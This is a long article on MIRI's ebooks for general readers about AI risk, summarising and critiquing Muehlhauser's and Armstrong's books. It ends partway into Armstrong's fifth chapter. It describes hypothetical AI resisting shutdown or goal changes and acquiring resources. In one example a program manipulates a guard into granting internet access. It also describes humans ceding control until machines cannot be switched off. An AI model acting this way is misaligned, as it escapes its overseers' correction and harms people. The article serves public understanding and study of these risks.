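# MIRI's ebooks on AI risk for general readers, 2013–2015

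## MIRI and its readers before the ebooks, 2000–2013

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. Between 2013 and 2015 it published three ebooks for readers with no background in the subject. Luke Muehlhauser's *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (2013) and Stuart Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* (2014) are short. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015) is a very long collection of essays, most of them about how to reason well. Each book contains some version of the warning that a sufficiently capable machine could carry out a simple instruction to the letter and bring about something nobody wanted.

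Yudkowsky was twenty when he, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation on 27 July 2000. Until January 2013 it was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, after the "singularity", a supposed moment when machines outstrip human intelligence and the future stops being predictable. According to the online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the founders' stated purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, "Friendly" meaning that its goals would be humane. Over the next three years Yudkowsky concluded that a machine could be far more intelligent than people without following human morality, and by 2007 the mission statement referred to "safe, stable" AI. On his website Yudkowsky asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

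He worried about superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds humans at achieving goals in almost every domain. A pocket calculator is far better than any accountant at long division but cannot win over a customer or plan a journey, whereas a superintelligence would outdo people by a similar margin at those tasks too. In Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014), a blogger who had once done odd jobs for MIRI summarized the fear for outsiders: a few key insights could quickly lead to computers so much smarter than humans that their decisions would settle almost everything about the future. MIRI calls such a rapid rise, in which machines improve their own design, an intelligence explosion.

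The other two authors came to the subject later. Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. He recalled in the *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that one of his first projects as an intern was helping the staff write their first strategic plan, on which he spent more than a hundred hours. Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford University. In 2012 he and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute examined a database of 257 predictions about AI and reported that forecasters in both the 1950s and the 2000s tended to expect AI in 15 to 25 years. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*, which announced the paper, now carries a note that an error in the dataset undermines the findings.

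### Why strangers were hard to convince

In its first years the Institute appealed mostly to people who already enjoyed thinking about the future. Yudkowsky ran a mailing list called SL4 for discussing superintelligent AI and transhumanism, the movement that hopes to overcome human biological limits through technology. The Institute sponsored transhumanist conferences in 2004 and 2005. The May 2004 issue of the Singularity Institute's bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, included an explanation of the singularity, a list of frequently asked questions and openings for volunteers.

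Muehlhauser later judged that these appeals had attracted the wrong audience. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, a personal assessment of the organisation's outreach, he wrote that they drew people with an "interest in future technology" rather than people "able to reason well". Yudkowsky would present a basic argument, such as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a machine of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Or he would argue that machines with very different goals would seek many of the same resources, such as energy and raw materials. Muehlhauser wrote that the replies resembled free association. He added that some helpful people did turn up, but not many of the others could follow an argument step by step.

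Muehlhauser joined a decade after MIRI was founded, so his account of the early audience is second-hand, and it makes MIRI's later course look good. Older evidence points the same way, though. Alignment Forum's *History of Less Wrong*, a wiki article, says that Yudkowsky was often annoyed by how his correspondents on SL4 reasoned, and that he tried and failed to teach people Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In April 2003, more than three years before he began the essays that made his name, he told the list about plans for a book on rationality that would attract talent.

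In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (October 2007), Yudkowsky gave his own explanation of why such conversations fail. Inferential distance is the number of unfamiliar steps between what a reader already believes and the conclusion of an argument. LessWrong's *Inferential Distance* illustrates the idea with evolution. A physicist who had never heard of evolution would know what counts as evidence and why scientists prefer simple explanations, so a biologist could start with the fossils. Someone with no scientific background would have to learn those ideas first, and few casual conversations last long enough for that.

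Yudkowsky argued that people misjudge the distance because their ancestors lived in bands of at most 200 with no writing. Someone who found a new oasis only had to say where it was, because everyone already knew what an oasis was for. A person who made a claim with no obvious support was a liar or a fool, and modern listeners still react that way. This evolutionary explanation is a conjecture that the essay does not test, but its practical advice does not depend on it. Yudkowsky advised speakers to begin with what the audience already accepts and to support each step before taking the next, because if they skip one, "the audience just thinks you're crazy".

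MIRI's argument depended on many disputed claims. A newcomer had to accept that people could build a machine smarter than themselves, perhaps within a century, and that it might improve itself faster than anyone could respond. They also had to accept that greater intelligence would not make the machine kind, and that even without being hostile it could displace humanity as a side effect of using up things people need to live. The Institute's newsletter mentioned carbon, oxygen and physical space. Most listeners already knew a different story from films, about malevolent robots. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a science journalist listed Yudkowsky among the smart people whose beliefs he found preposterous, next to a geneticist who believed in the resurrection of Jesus. He recalled that when he interviewed Yudkowsky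 in 2008 "it didn't go well".

In 2006 Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and others began writing on *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about how people can bring their beliefs closer to reality. From August 2007 to May 2009 Yudkowsky published there every day. He suspected that a daily deadline would make him write faster, and called the experiment "a smashing success". MIRI (2015) counts several hundred essays from 2006 to 2009, known together as the Sequences. In February 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, and moved his old posts there to be its first content. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, they attracted "a large community of readers and writers" interested in human rationality. In 2010 he began *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would.

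Muehlhauser called this indirect outreach, which meant first interesting people in rationality or a related idea and bringing up superintelligence later, when it would take less explaining. Direct outreach meant telling them about the risk itself. His evidence that indirect outreach worked came from asking people in conversation how they had come across MIRI, whenever they first did something useful for it, such as giving money or doing research. The most common answer was the Harry Potter story, followed by the Sequences. He gave no tallies, and he asked only people who had ended up helping. A popular story would produce more helpers than an obscure mailing list even if its readers reasoned no better, because it had more readers.

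A comparison of MIRI's own talks is slightly better evidence. In 2013 its staff spoke about superintelligence at Stanford, Oxford, Facebook and two smaller technology companies, and at a gathering of effective altruists, who try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. Donations followed the talk to the effective altruists. Muehlhauser had no specific evidence that the other talks had done more than keep MIRI in touch with people it already knew. He recalled audiences of about 15 to 50 people at each talk, and warned that later data might overturn his conclusions.

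### What a newcomer could read in 2012

By 2012 the Institute and its friends had written a great deal, but very little of it was suitable for a curious newcomer to read in an evening. Most of it was on LessWrong. The Sequences contained the arguments about AI, but Yudkowsky had scattered these among essays on probability, evolution and the philosophy of language. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Overcoming Bias*, warned that the material was "heavily interdependent", suggested reading it in chronological order and pointed readers to a graph of which posts depended on which. During 2012 the Institute also improved more than 120 pages of LessWrong's wiki, where readers could look up unfamiliar terms from "AI takeoff" to "whole brain emulation".

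The Institute served academic readers better. Yudkowsky had contributed chapters to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, and the Institute claimed more than thirty research papers by the end of 2012. Further chapters were forthcoming, and MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) lists four in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a peer-reviewed Springer collection. The Institute's website also offered a concise summary of its case, "Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence".

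Anyone who preferred listening could turn to the Singularity Summit, a conference the Institute had run every year since 2006. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page gives the usual attendance as over 800 and offers recordings of the talks. Speakers included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. The talks also covered neuroscience, human enhancement and many other subjects, so a newcomer could listen to several without learning why the Institute was worried about AI.

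Nobody had written a short book introducing AI risk to general readers. One LessWrong reader later recalled telling MIRI for years that it needed a blurb of roughly 200 words, an article of 2,000, a short book of 20,000 and a long one of 200,000. As late as August 2013, another forum member compiled a "mix tape" of existing texts, *Engaging First Introductions to AI Risk*, for readers who could judge an argument but did not know the jargon. Yudkowsky had written sixteen of the twenty pieces, nearly all of them blog posts. The compiler added a dozen questions for which he still wanted a clear, compact article, including why anyone should expect an intelligence explosion to be fast and why it is hard to give a machine predictable goals. He wrote that he had seen most of these answered, but "awkwardly, abstractly, or in the context of much longer texts".

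In the discussion below the list, Muehlhauser called his own survey of open problems, "So You Want to Save the World", "embarrassingly inadequate" because it was too cheeky in tone and vague about problems it should have described. He had made a similar admission the year before to Holden Karnofsky, who ran GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, so donations were at stake. Karnofsky published a long critique of the Institute in May 2012, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, and included Muehlhauser's comment on a draft. Muehlhauser said that some of the complaints were correct and that others were mistaken, but that the Institute had never answered the mistaken ones "in clear argumentative writing". Karnofsky was sympathetic and had studied the organisation closely, but he could not find the replies because nobody had written them down properly.

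### The turn from outreach to mathematics

At this point MIRI's leaders decided to do less popular writing. In mid-2012 Singularity University, an unrelated company that taught executives about new technology, offered to buy the Summit, and the Institute provisionally decided to cut back its outreach if the sale went through. Singularity University (2012) announced the purchase on 6 December. The company also took over the Singularity Institute's brand and the address singularity.org, so the Institute had to find another name. Muehlhauser remarked in the announcement that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000. Most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". Muehlhauser told supporters that twelve years of movement-building had produced a community large enough to hire researchers from, and summed up the position as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough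 to Pivot to Research". The Institute's other public activity, training in rationality, had already moved to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality.

*MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013), published on 13 April 2013, set out the full reasoning for putting less effort into public outreach. MIRI was unsure that more outreach would add much, and FHI at Oxford and a new centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge had begun to do the same work with a university prestige that MIRI could not match. MIRI also decided against investing much in further explanatory papers, partly because Bostrom was finishing a book on superintelligence. But that book was a scholarly monograph, so it would not give the LessWrong reader the 20,000 words he wanted.

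MIRI would put the money and time into mathematics. It wanted to state parts of the problem so precisely that a mathematician could work on them, for example how a system that rewrites itself can trust the reasoning of its successor. Muehlhauser's argument for this choice again rested on inferential distance. He wrote that strategic research on AI risk rarely caught on in universities because it rested on several assumptions that other researchers might not share. A mathematician could work on a precisely stated problem without accepting those assumptions or even thinking the problem important. As an example, he cited Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, who had read and commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI's posting it on its blog. Workshops were also cheap, at about $5,000 each. By the count in the research part of its *2013 in Review*, MIRI released roughly as much technical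 work that year as in all its earlier years combined.

On the same day as the strategy, MIRI (2013) announced on its blog that *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* was available as an ebook. Muehlhauser had written the text earlier and the ebook cost little to produce, so releasing it conflicted less with the strategy than it might seem. A second ebook that year, of a debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky about how fast an intelligence explosion would be, also reused old blog posts. Armstrong had written *Smarter Than Us* in late 2012, but its release was delayed by more than a year because no one on the staff had time to turn it into an ebook. Muehlhauser listed it as an exception to the policy of limiting outreach. In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), he proposed to reduce public outreach further and leave most of it to Oxford, Cambridge and others. But he classed the planned ebook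 of the Sequences as indirect outreach, which he meant to increase.

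## Facing the Intelligence Explosion, 2011–2013

In 2011 Muehlhauser began posting his book chapter by chapter on a website called "Facing the Singularity", and readers sent him corrections as he wrote. According to the site's Swedish pages, *Att spela Tabu med ”Intelligens”* (2011), the chapter on what intelligence means, went up on 15 December 2011, and *AI-problemet, med lösningar* (2012), the second-to-last chapter, on 3 March 2012. Muehlhauser withdrew his first version of the chapter on the intelligence explosion because he was unhappy with it, and wrote another. In April 2013 MIRI released the collected chapters as *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, a pay-what-you-want ebook.

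The new title avoided "singularity", a word with too many meanings. Chalmers (2016), in *The Singularity*, traces the word to a 1983 opinion article by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He gives both a loose sense, unpredictable change, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Muehlhauser needed neither, and "intelligence explosion" refers to a particular process. He also dropped the phrase "the human era will be over" from the website's introduction, after one reader objected that the human era need not end if things went well.

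### Seven chapters before the machines

The book has fifteen chapters, and Muehlhauser doesn't tell his readers that they are "ready to talk about AI" until the end of the seventh. The first, *My Own Story*, is about him because, he explains, knowing where he comes from gives readers some evidence about how far to trust him. He grew up as an evangelical Christian, lost his faith and started a popular blog called Common Sense Atheism. Around the middle of 2010, his interest in rationality led him to LessWrong, where he found a 1965 paragraph by the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and so on. Muehlhauser spent a week looking for counterarguments and then accepted that an intelligence explosion was likely, as long as science continued to progress. He left his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley.

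Muehlhauser imagines a critic who says that he was raised to expect the return of Christ, lost his sense of epic purpose, and found another one in the singularity. He replies that a theory about his motives doesn't change the evidence, though he concedes that his psychology is relevant to how people should weigh his words. He also mentions readers of his blog who had thought the subject "pretty kooky" until he took it up. That reply is weak, since their trust in him isn't evidence about machines. One early reader worried that people would read the chapter as the story of a man who had exchanged one religion for another.

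*From Skepticism to Technical Rationality* addresses atheists and skeptics, who already know some useful rules of thumb, such as that correlation does not imply causation. Muehlhauser tells them that cognitive scientists have spent forty years on a more exact understanding of rationality. Logic and probability theory describe how to arrive at true beliefs, and decision theory describes how to act to get what one wants. A cognitive bias is a particular way of breaking these rules. Muehlhauser calls skill at forming true beliefs epistemic rationality, and skill at achieving goals instrumental rationality. He writes that this understanding of rationality is the main reason he takes the problems of machine superintelligence seriously.

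Decision theory doesn't specify which goals to have. Someone can be instrumentally rational in the pursuit of money, world peace or a complete set of Belgian stamps. A reader who accepts this is partway to accepting that a machine could be superb at achieving a worthless goal. Films instead portray rational beings as cold, like Spock in *Star Trek*, and Muehlhauser spends the next chapter explaining why Spock is not rational.

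Even so, the order is demanding for a newcomer. In the fifth chapter, Muehlhauser writes that people who really want to know what is true will spend thousands of hours studying the laws of thought and how humans break them. One reader calculated that this meant at least three hours a day, almost every day, for two years. Muehlhauser followed Yudkowsky's advice to speakers to begin with what their audience already accepts, but he had the readers of an atheist blog in mind. A churchgoer who had heard on the radio about dangerous computers would have to get through a deconversion story and a theory of belief before learning what the danger was. In MIRI's terms, these opening chapters were indirect outreach in a work of direct outreach. Most of the later argument would make sense without them.

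### Intelligence, and how much more of it there could be

*Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* takes its title from a party game in which players describe a word without using it or closely related words. Muehlhauser suggests describing "intelligence" this way, because people who argue about whether a machine could be intelligent often mean different things by the word. He begins with 71 definitions collected by the AI researcher Shane Legg. Their common features amount to an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, lacks that range and would be helpless in a lake.

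Muehlhauser then corrects for an agent's resources. If Bill Gates gave him ten billion dollars, he could achieve far more, but nobody would say he had become more intelligent. So he divides an agent's power to achieve its goals across many domains by the resources it uses, and calls the result "efficient cross-domain optimization".

Muehlhauser's definition only sets out how he uses the word "intelligence", and he tells readers that they need not like it. It removes the word's flattering associations by leaving out wisdom, kindness and consciousness. Dividing by resources is more awkward, because a capable agent can acquire more of them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, told Muehlhauser that he preferred to divide by the resources an agent starts with, since how much it has later depends on how good it is at getting more. Muehlhauser agreed, but left the chapter unchanged because the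 qualification would have broken the flow.

*Plenty of Room Above Us* argues that human intelligence is not a natural limit. Evolution stopped where it did because of accidents such as the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal. The gap between Einstein and a village idiot is much smaller than the gap between the village idiot and a mouse. A machine could have several advantages over a brain. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or slower, and a machine can send them about four million times faster. A brain cannot quickly do a calculation that needs more than a hundred steps in sequence, so it runs many short ones in parallel, whereas a computer can do both long sequential calculations and parallel ones. Engineers could build a machine the size of a city and design it to reason by the rules of probability from the start. It could also inspect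 and rewrite its own workings, which people can hardly do.

The hardware figures make it hard to believe that intelligence has to stop at the human level, but they do not show that anyone knows how to use the extra capacity. Faster signals alone do not make a program think faster, or think at all. The last two advantages also look weaker now than the others. Muehlhauser wrote that engineers could build machines on approximations of ideal Bayesian reasoning, and that this was already a leading approach. Neural networks later came to dominate AI instead. Engineers train them on data and cannot easily interpret the result, and a machine of this kind would not automatically understand its own design.

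### The bicycle and the burning building

Muehlhauser discusses what machines might want before he explains how they might become powerful. The twelfth chapter, *Value is Complex and Fragile*, begins with his friend Niel, who asked a virtual assistant in India to find a bike he could buy that same day. Her first list covered sellers all over the world. When he told her the bike had to be in Oxford, she sent a long list of mostly expensive ones. When he asked for an inexpensive one, she found children's bikes. He then explained that it had to fit an adult man, and she sent a list of adult bikes that needed repair.

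The story shows how little of a request people put into words. Niel never said that the bike should work, because he did not think he had to. Muehlhauser says that people usually understand each other better than this because evolution gave them similar minds and a shared common sense. A mind with a different origin would lack that common sense. He imagines explaining to such a mind how to bake a cake and having to tell it not to use squid, gamma radiation or Toyotas.

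But the assistant was human, with all the evolved common sense that Muehlhauser says a machine would lack, and she still got it wrong four times. She may have been careless or known little about what Niel could afford, so explaining her failure does not require a strange kind of mind. Her mistakes were also harmless, since Niel could read each list, see what was wrong and write back, and the answers got closer each time. The story therefore supports the claim that short instructions leave out most of their conditions. It does not show whether a superintelligence would be as bad at guessing those conditions as she was, whether it would act on a correct guess, or whether anyone could correct it after the first mistake.

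Muehlhauser moves from a nuisance to a catastrophe with a thought experiment borrowed from Yudkowsky. The Outcome Pump is a mindless device that makes some outcomes more probable and others less. Your mother is trapped in a burning building and you are in a wheelchair, so you tell the pump to get her out. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear of the building. The pump has a Regret Button that rolls back time, so you ask again, this time ruling out an explosion, and she falls from a window and breaks her neck. After a dozen more attempts, you specify that within ten minutes she must be sitting comfortably in the chair beside you, with no physical or mental damage, and you define "mother" by her genes. Thirteen firemen rush in. One brings her out safely, and the others die or suffer crippling injuries.

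Each time the wish comes true as stated. Muehlhauser explains that a better wording would not help because nobody has a complete list of their wishes in their head. You recognised that you wanted your mother rescued without the loss of a dozen firemen only when you saw the result. There are too many possible results to go through in advance, just as there are too many chess positions to program a computer with a move for each one. He concludes that the only safe wish-granter is one that, in Yudkowsky's words, "shares all your judgment criteria".

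MIRI calls this claim complexity of value: what humans care about cannot be reduced to one short rule. Muehlhauser allows that an AI could in principle work out what a person would approve of from a complete map of their brain, since a brain is finite. His own comparison to chess suggests a less drastic route. Programmers built machines that beat everyone at chess by searching ahead and scoring positions instead of looking up moves. Something similar might work for values if a machine could learn to judge outcomes as people do, and in a later chapter Muehlhauser lists better ways of learning human preferences among the open research problems. The burning building example rules out writing the whole list by hand. It less clearly rules out every principle anyone might propose, although he says that "none of them will work".

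The second half of the chapter is about fragility of value, the claim that leaving out one part of human values can make an optimised future almost worthless. Muehlhauser quotes at length from Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile*. A mind with nearly every human value except boredom, our dislike of doing the same thing again and again, might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another might value the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything real, and so feel that it had helped a friend who didn't exist. A third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose omission would be fatal, but not that this is true of every value.

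Most readers will probably agree that these futures are bleak, but they are bleak because the machine has complete control and never stops. If people could still switch it off, a machine with no sense of boredom would be tiresome at worst. The fragility argument therefore depends on the machine having power that Muehlhauser describes only in the next chapter, and a newcomer who reads in order has to take that power on trust.

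### From Good's paragraph to an explosion

*Intelligence Explosion* begins with two bored spirits who watch the universe for nine billion years. Then a molecule copies itself. Some of the copies contain errors, a few of these copy themselves better than the original, and eventually there are brains. Humans share 99 percent of their coding DNA with chimpanzees, so the spirits might have expected them to do only slightly better than chimpanzees. Instead, humans developed farming, writing and science, and went into space. Muehlhauser concludes that changing how a mind works can have enormous effects. Evolution made this change blindly, and a programmer with some foresight can search for such changes much faster.

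The comparison gives a reason to think that a smarter species can transform the world, but it is weaker evidence about minds that redesign themselves. In Muehlhauser's account, crops led to settled life, then to trade, writing and specialised work, none of which altered people's brains. People got further by accumulating knowledge and dividing labour.

For the step to self-improvement Muehlhauser relies on Good, whose argument is short:

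1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

The third statement follows from the first two. The fourth requires a further assumption about how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 percent to a machine's original ability, and every later one adds half as much as the one before. The machine can then keep improving itself forever without gaining more than 20 percent. If each redesign adds at least as much as the last, there is no such limit.

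Muehlhauser gives an example of self-improvement that stalled: EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980 that could modify some of its own rules for making discoveries. The new rules worked better and led to a few more modifications, and then progress stopped. Muehlhauser also quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky compares an early AI to a baby that its programmers have to push along. Yudkowsky writes that the AI "eventually" becomes good enough to make improvements large enough to cascade into others. This describes an intelligence explosion, but neither the passage nor the rest of the chapter gives a reason to expect that the gains will stop shrinking, so Muehlhauser asserts the book's central point without arguing for it.

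Critics focused on this gap. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* raises the possibility that each gain in intelligence takes more computation and time than it is worth. A perfectly rational machine might then do better to pursue its goals with the intelligence it already had. The software engineer Ramez Naam, whose objection appears in *When Machines Improve Machines*, pointed out that people already use their latest technology to build the next generation of it, so the loop is less new than it sounds. Neither objection rules out an explosion, but both show that its speed depends on the returns on research, which Good's definition does not settle. The idea has survived in more cautious forms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) opens by claiming that AI able to accelerate research "could" produce a century of technological progress in a few years.

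Muehlhauser quotes Good as calling the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, but omits Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

### Why almost any goal would do

At the end of the chapter, Muehlhauser compares future humans to chimpanzees who are in no position to negotiate, and writes of the machines that "our future will depend on what they want". MIRI's usual explanation of why a machine with a harmless interest might still be dangerous came from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose articles Muehlhauser had read before he moved to Berkeley.

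A machine whose only goal is to prove as many theorems as it can would have a reason to acquire more computers, and the metal and electricity they need. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off or giving it a different goal, because it would then prove fewer theorems or none. Greater intelligence would help it too. A machine built to make paperclips or cure malaria could reason the same way. Writers on AI call these aims convergent instrumental goals, because machines with very different final goals would all find them useful as means. A machine pursuing them could displace people without being hostile to them.

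The reasoning is strongest for a goal with no natural end, such as proving as many theorems as possible. A machine told to prove one theorem and then stop has much less to gain from a second power station. A machine may also have a reason to seize resources but not act on it, because seizing them can be expensive or risky. If its abilities are modest, it might do better to pay for its electricity. Both objections are weaker for a more powerful machine with a more ambitious goal, which is the case that worried MIRI.

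Muehlhauser does not set out these steps in his chapters on value and on the intelligence explosion. He comes closest in his definition of intelligence, where he says that resources amplify an agent's power to steer the future. If so, nearly every agent has a reason to want more resources, but he does not draw that conclusion there. The ebook's *Bibliography* does include a paper by Omohundro.

### What readers should do about it

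In *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, Muehlhauser compares humanity to a boulder balanced on a mountain peak. It cannot stay there, and it may roll down towards extinction or, less likely, towards a worldwide dictatorship that halts science. The third possibility is an intelligence explosion that people control. That would require research on making AI safe to get ahead of research on making it powerful, but he thinks the safety research is falling further behind.

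He gives examples of the safety problems and tells readers they may skip the "scary technical jargon". One is the problem of self-rewriting machines that MIRI took up in its mathematical work. Another arises when a machine learns better physics and its new picture of the world no longer includes the things its goal refers to. If a programmer had defined the goal in terms of atoms, for instance, it might mean nothing to a machine that had stopped thinking in atoms. Muehlhauser suggests that readers who cannot work on such problems give money to organisations like MIRI and FHI, or persuade other people, especially AI researchers, philanthropists and clever young people, to take the subject seriously.

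The last chapter, *Engineering Utopia*, is about the reward. Muehlhauser describes a life without pain, ageing or involuntary poverty, in which people could live for a lifetime inside a simulation of Pandora, the fictional world of the film *Avatar*. He argues that no law of physics forbids any of it. He calls these examples a bare minimum and expects the real outcome to be completely different. They give the reader hope after several grim chapters. A suspicious reader will also notice that Muehlhauser, who began the book by denying that he had found a substitute for religion, is now offering an end to death.

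### The same argument for scholars

While he was posting the web chapters, Muehlhauser co-wrote two academic chapters for *Singularity Hypotheses*, the Springer collection. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) open with a Vinge joke that also appears in the ebook, that computers will be as smart as humans "but only briefly", but their claims are more guarded than the ebook's. They review the evidence for and against a "substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100, and for a "good chance" that vastly superhuman AI would follow. Last, they claim that an uncontrolled explosion "could" destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. They also write that a machine's reasons to improve itself "may" set off a feedback loop.

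The ebook's first page runs together claims that a reader could accept or doubt separately. Muehlhauser writes there that machines will surpass human abilities "sometime this century", and calls that event the intelligence explosion. But machines might overtake people slowly, without an explosion. Later he says that AI is coming "provided that scientific progress continues", which is a reason to expect it eventually but doesn't establish when.

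The ebook dismisses the search for one simple principle in a few sentences. In the other chapter, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) try several and describe how each goes wrong. They replace the Outcome Pump with a Golem Genie, named after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as it is told. The genie will return in fifty years and enforce throughout the universe whatever moral principles you give it. Told to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that each repeat one delightful moment. A machine whose goal was to minimise human suffering could kill everyone painlessly. If it had to satisfy as many human desires as possible, it might find it easier to alter people's brains until all they wanted was to lie on the ground.

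They are also franker about the limits of such stories. They call the stories "intuition pumps", say that they cannot predict exactly how a machine would behave, and turn to psychology and neuroscience for further evidence that human values are complex. Their genie has two properties, enormous power and complete literalness. They argue that a superintelligent machine would resemble it because human common sense is "not necessarily present" in an artificial mind, which leaves open the possibility that it might be. Their notes restrict the case further, to a single AI, although several might compete, and to a future design with goals about the state of the world. They exclude the reinforcement learning agents of their day, which learned by maximising a reward and might never become superintelligent.

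A general reader would probably not have finished either academic chapter. Muehlhauser and Helm cite sources in almost every sentence and write "machine superoptimizer" throughout, so that readers won't picture a clever person and assume it is decent. In the ebook, Muehlhauser uses a bee and a beaver to explain what he means by intelligence, and his bicycle example is easier to remember than anything in the academic chapters. One early reader of the web version told him that its chatty style was much easier to read than his formal writing.

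To achieve this, Muehlhauser mainly gave up the word "chance", which he did not need to do. Suppose a reader put the odds of human-level AI by 2100 at one in two, and the odds of an intelligence explosion after that also at one in two. The combined chance would be one in four, which is ample reason to fund safety research. That reader would have to reject the ebook's first sentence but could still follow all the advice in its fourteenth chapter.

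## Smarter Than Us, 2014: why instructions to a superintelligent machine fail

Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* (2014) makes much the same case as *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, but discusses machines from the first page. MIRI commissioned the book and announced it on 17 February 2014 in *New eBook* (2014). It has eleven short chapters and runs to 51 pages in Apple's edition. When a LessWrong member asked what regulars would gain from it, Armstrong promised "the usual arguments" in an easier form, plus a short story (*“Smarter than us” is out!*). The LessWrong reader who had spent years asking MIRI for a 20,000-word text replied that this was the one, and that he would send people to it from then on.

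### A Terminator and a laptop

*Smarter Than Us* opens with a short story about a killer robot. Skynet, the hostile computer network of the *Terminator* films, usually sends such robots back in time to kill dangerous humans, but this one must destroy another artificial intelligence, a program on a laptop in a university IT department. Someone has propped open the department's security door with a fire extinguisher. The robot has already machine-gunned the building, because "there was a certain image to maintain", and needs one more bullet for the laptop. IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technology, put these opening pages on its website.

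The program has no weapon, cannot lie and can only talk, but it is more dangerous than the Terminator. Armstrong explains why in the second chapter. People evolved to fear large, strong animals, and the Terminator frightens us because it resembles one. Goodreads' *Smarter Than Us Quotes*, a page of passages chosen by readers, includes his description of the robot as "an armed and armored bear". Humans long ago learned to deal with bears by being cleverer than them, and a machine cleverer than humans would have the same advantage over us.

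The detail about lying matters for the rest of the book because a ban on lying restricts only what a program says, while the danger comes from what its listeners do next. Suppose a program knows that the guard beside it has a sick daughter. It could truthfully tell him that it can find a cure but would need an internet connection, without mentioning what else it would do with the connection. The program would be as honest as its programmers had asked, but this would not protect them.

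Armstrong decides how his Terminator responds, so the story is no evidence that talk would work on a real guard. But it does dispel the image of AI as a film robot, which most newcomers started with, and it takes far less time to read than Muehlhauser's seven chapters on rationality.

### Power before values

Armstrong reverses Muehlhauser's order. His third and fourth chapters discuss what intelligence is and how powerful it could make a machine, before he asks what people should tell the machine to do.

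He uses Legg's definition of intelligence and leaves aside whether a machine has an inner life. What counts is its effect on the world. He then picks out three skills: social ability, technological development and economic ability. Armstrong's argument about them has three steps:

1. An AI with any one of these skills at a superhuman level would probably soon dominate the world.
2. An AI that reached the human level in one of them would probably soon go beyond it.
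3. So if programmers give a computer even one of the skills, either AIs or people who use AIs will dominate.

The first step is plausible because a machine could use any one skill to obtain the others. If it traded better than any bank, it could pay engineers and hire lobbyists. The second is plausible because programs are easy to copy and to run on faster hardware. A company with one program as good as its best engineer could soon have a thousand copies of it.

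Both steps leave something out. A brilliant AI trader still faces laws, rivals and other people's machines, and some of what it tries to predict may be unpredictable. A thousand copies of a good engineer may all get stuck on the same problem. The conclusion also combines two very different futures. If people with AI end up in charge, the main worry is what those people want, whereas the later chapters are about a machine that misinterprets what somebody wants. A Goodreads reviewer wrote in 2024 that he found the arguments intuitively plausible but the book too short to make a convincing case for such bold conclusions.

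Armstrong describes another way humans could lose control to machines, and it requires fewer assumptions. People hand over control because each step is profitable, without any machine having to seize it. Checking a machine's decisions slows it down, so a firm that lets its machine decide will do better than one that waits for a manager to approve each step. This puts every firm under pressure to stop checking. In the end humans make only a few key decisions. By then machines may be running the power supply and much else that people depend on, and nobody may understand the whole system well enough to switch it off.

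In either case, people lose the chance to correct a misunderstood instruction. Niel, in Muehlhauser's bicycle story, could reject four useless lists and ask for a fifth, but people instructing Armstrong's machine may not get a second attempt. This is why Armstrong cares so much about the first instruction.

### Three instructions and their repairs

The fifth chapter, *Talking to an Alien Mind*, explains why even a careful person gives bad instructions. Armstrong points out that human brains evolved to understand other humans, which is why programming takes years to learn and programmers keep making mistakes. People rely on one another to work out what they leave unsaid. Someone who asks a colleague to "tell everyone about lunch" expects her to know that "everyone" means the six people in the team, but a mailing program given the same instruction might write to all 4,000 employees.

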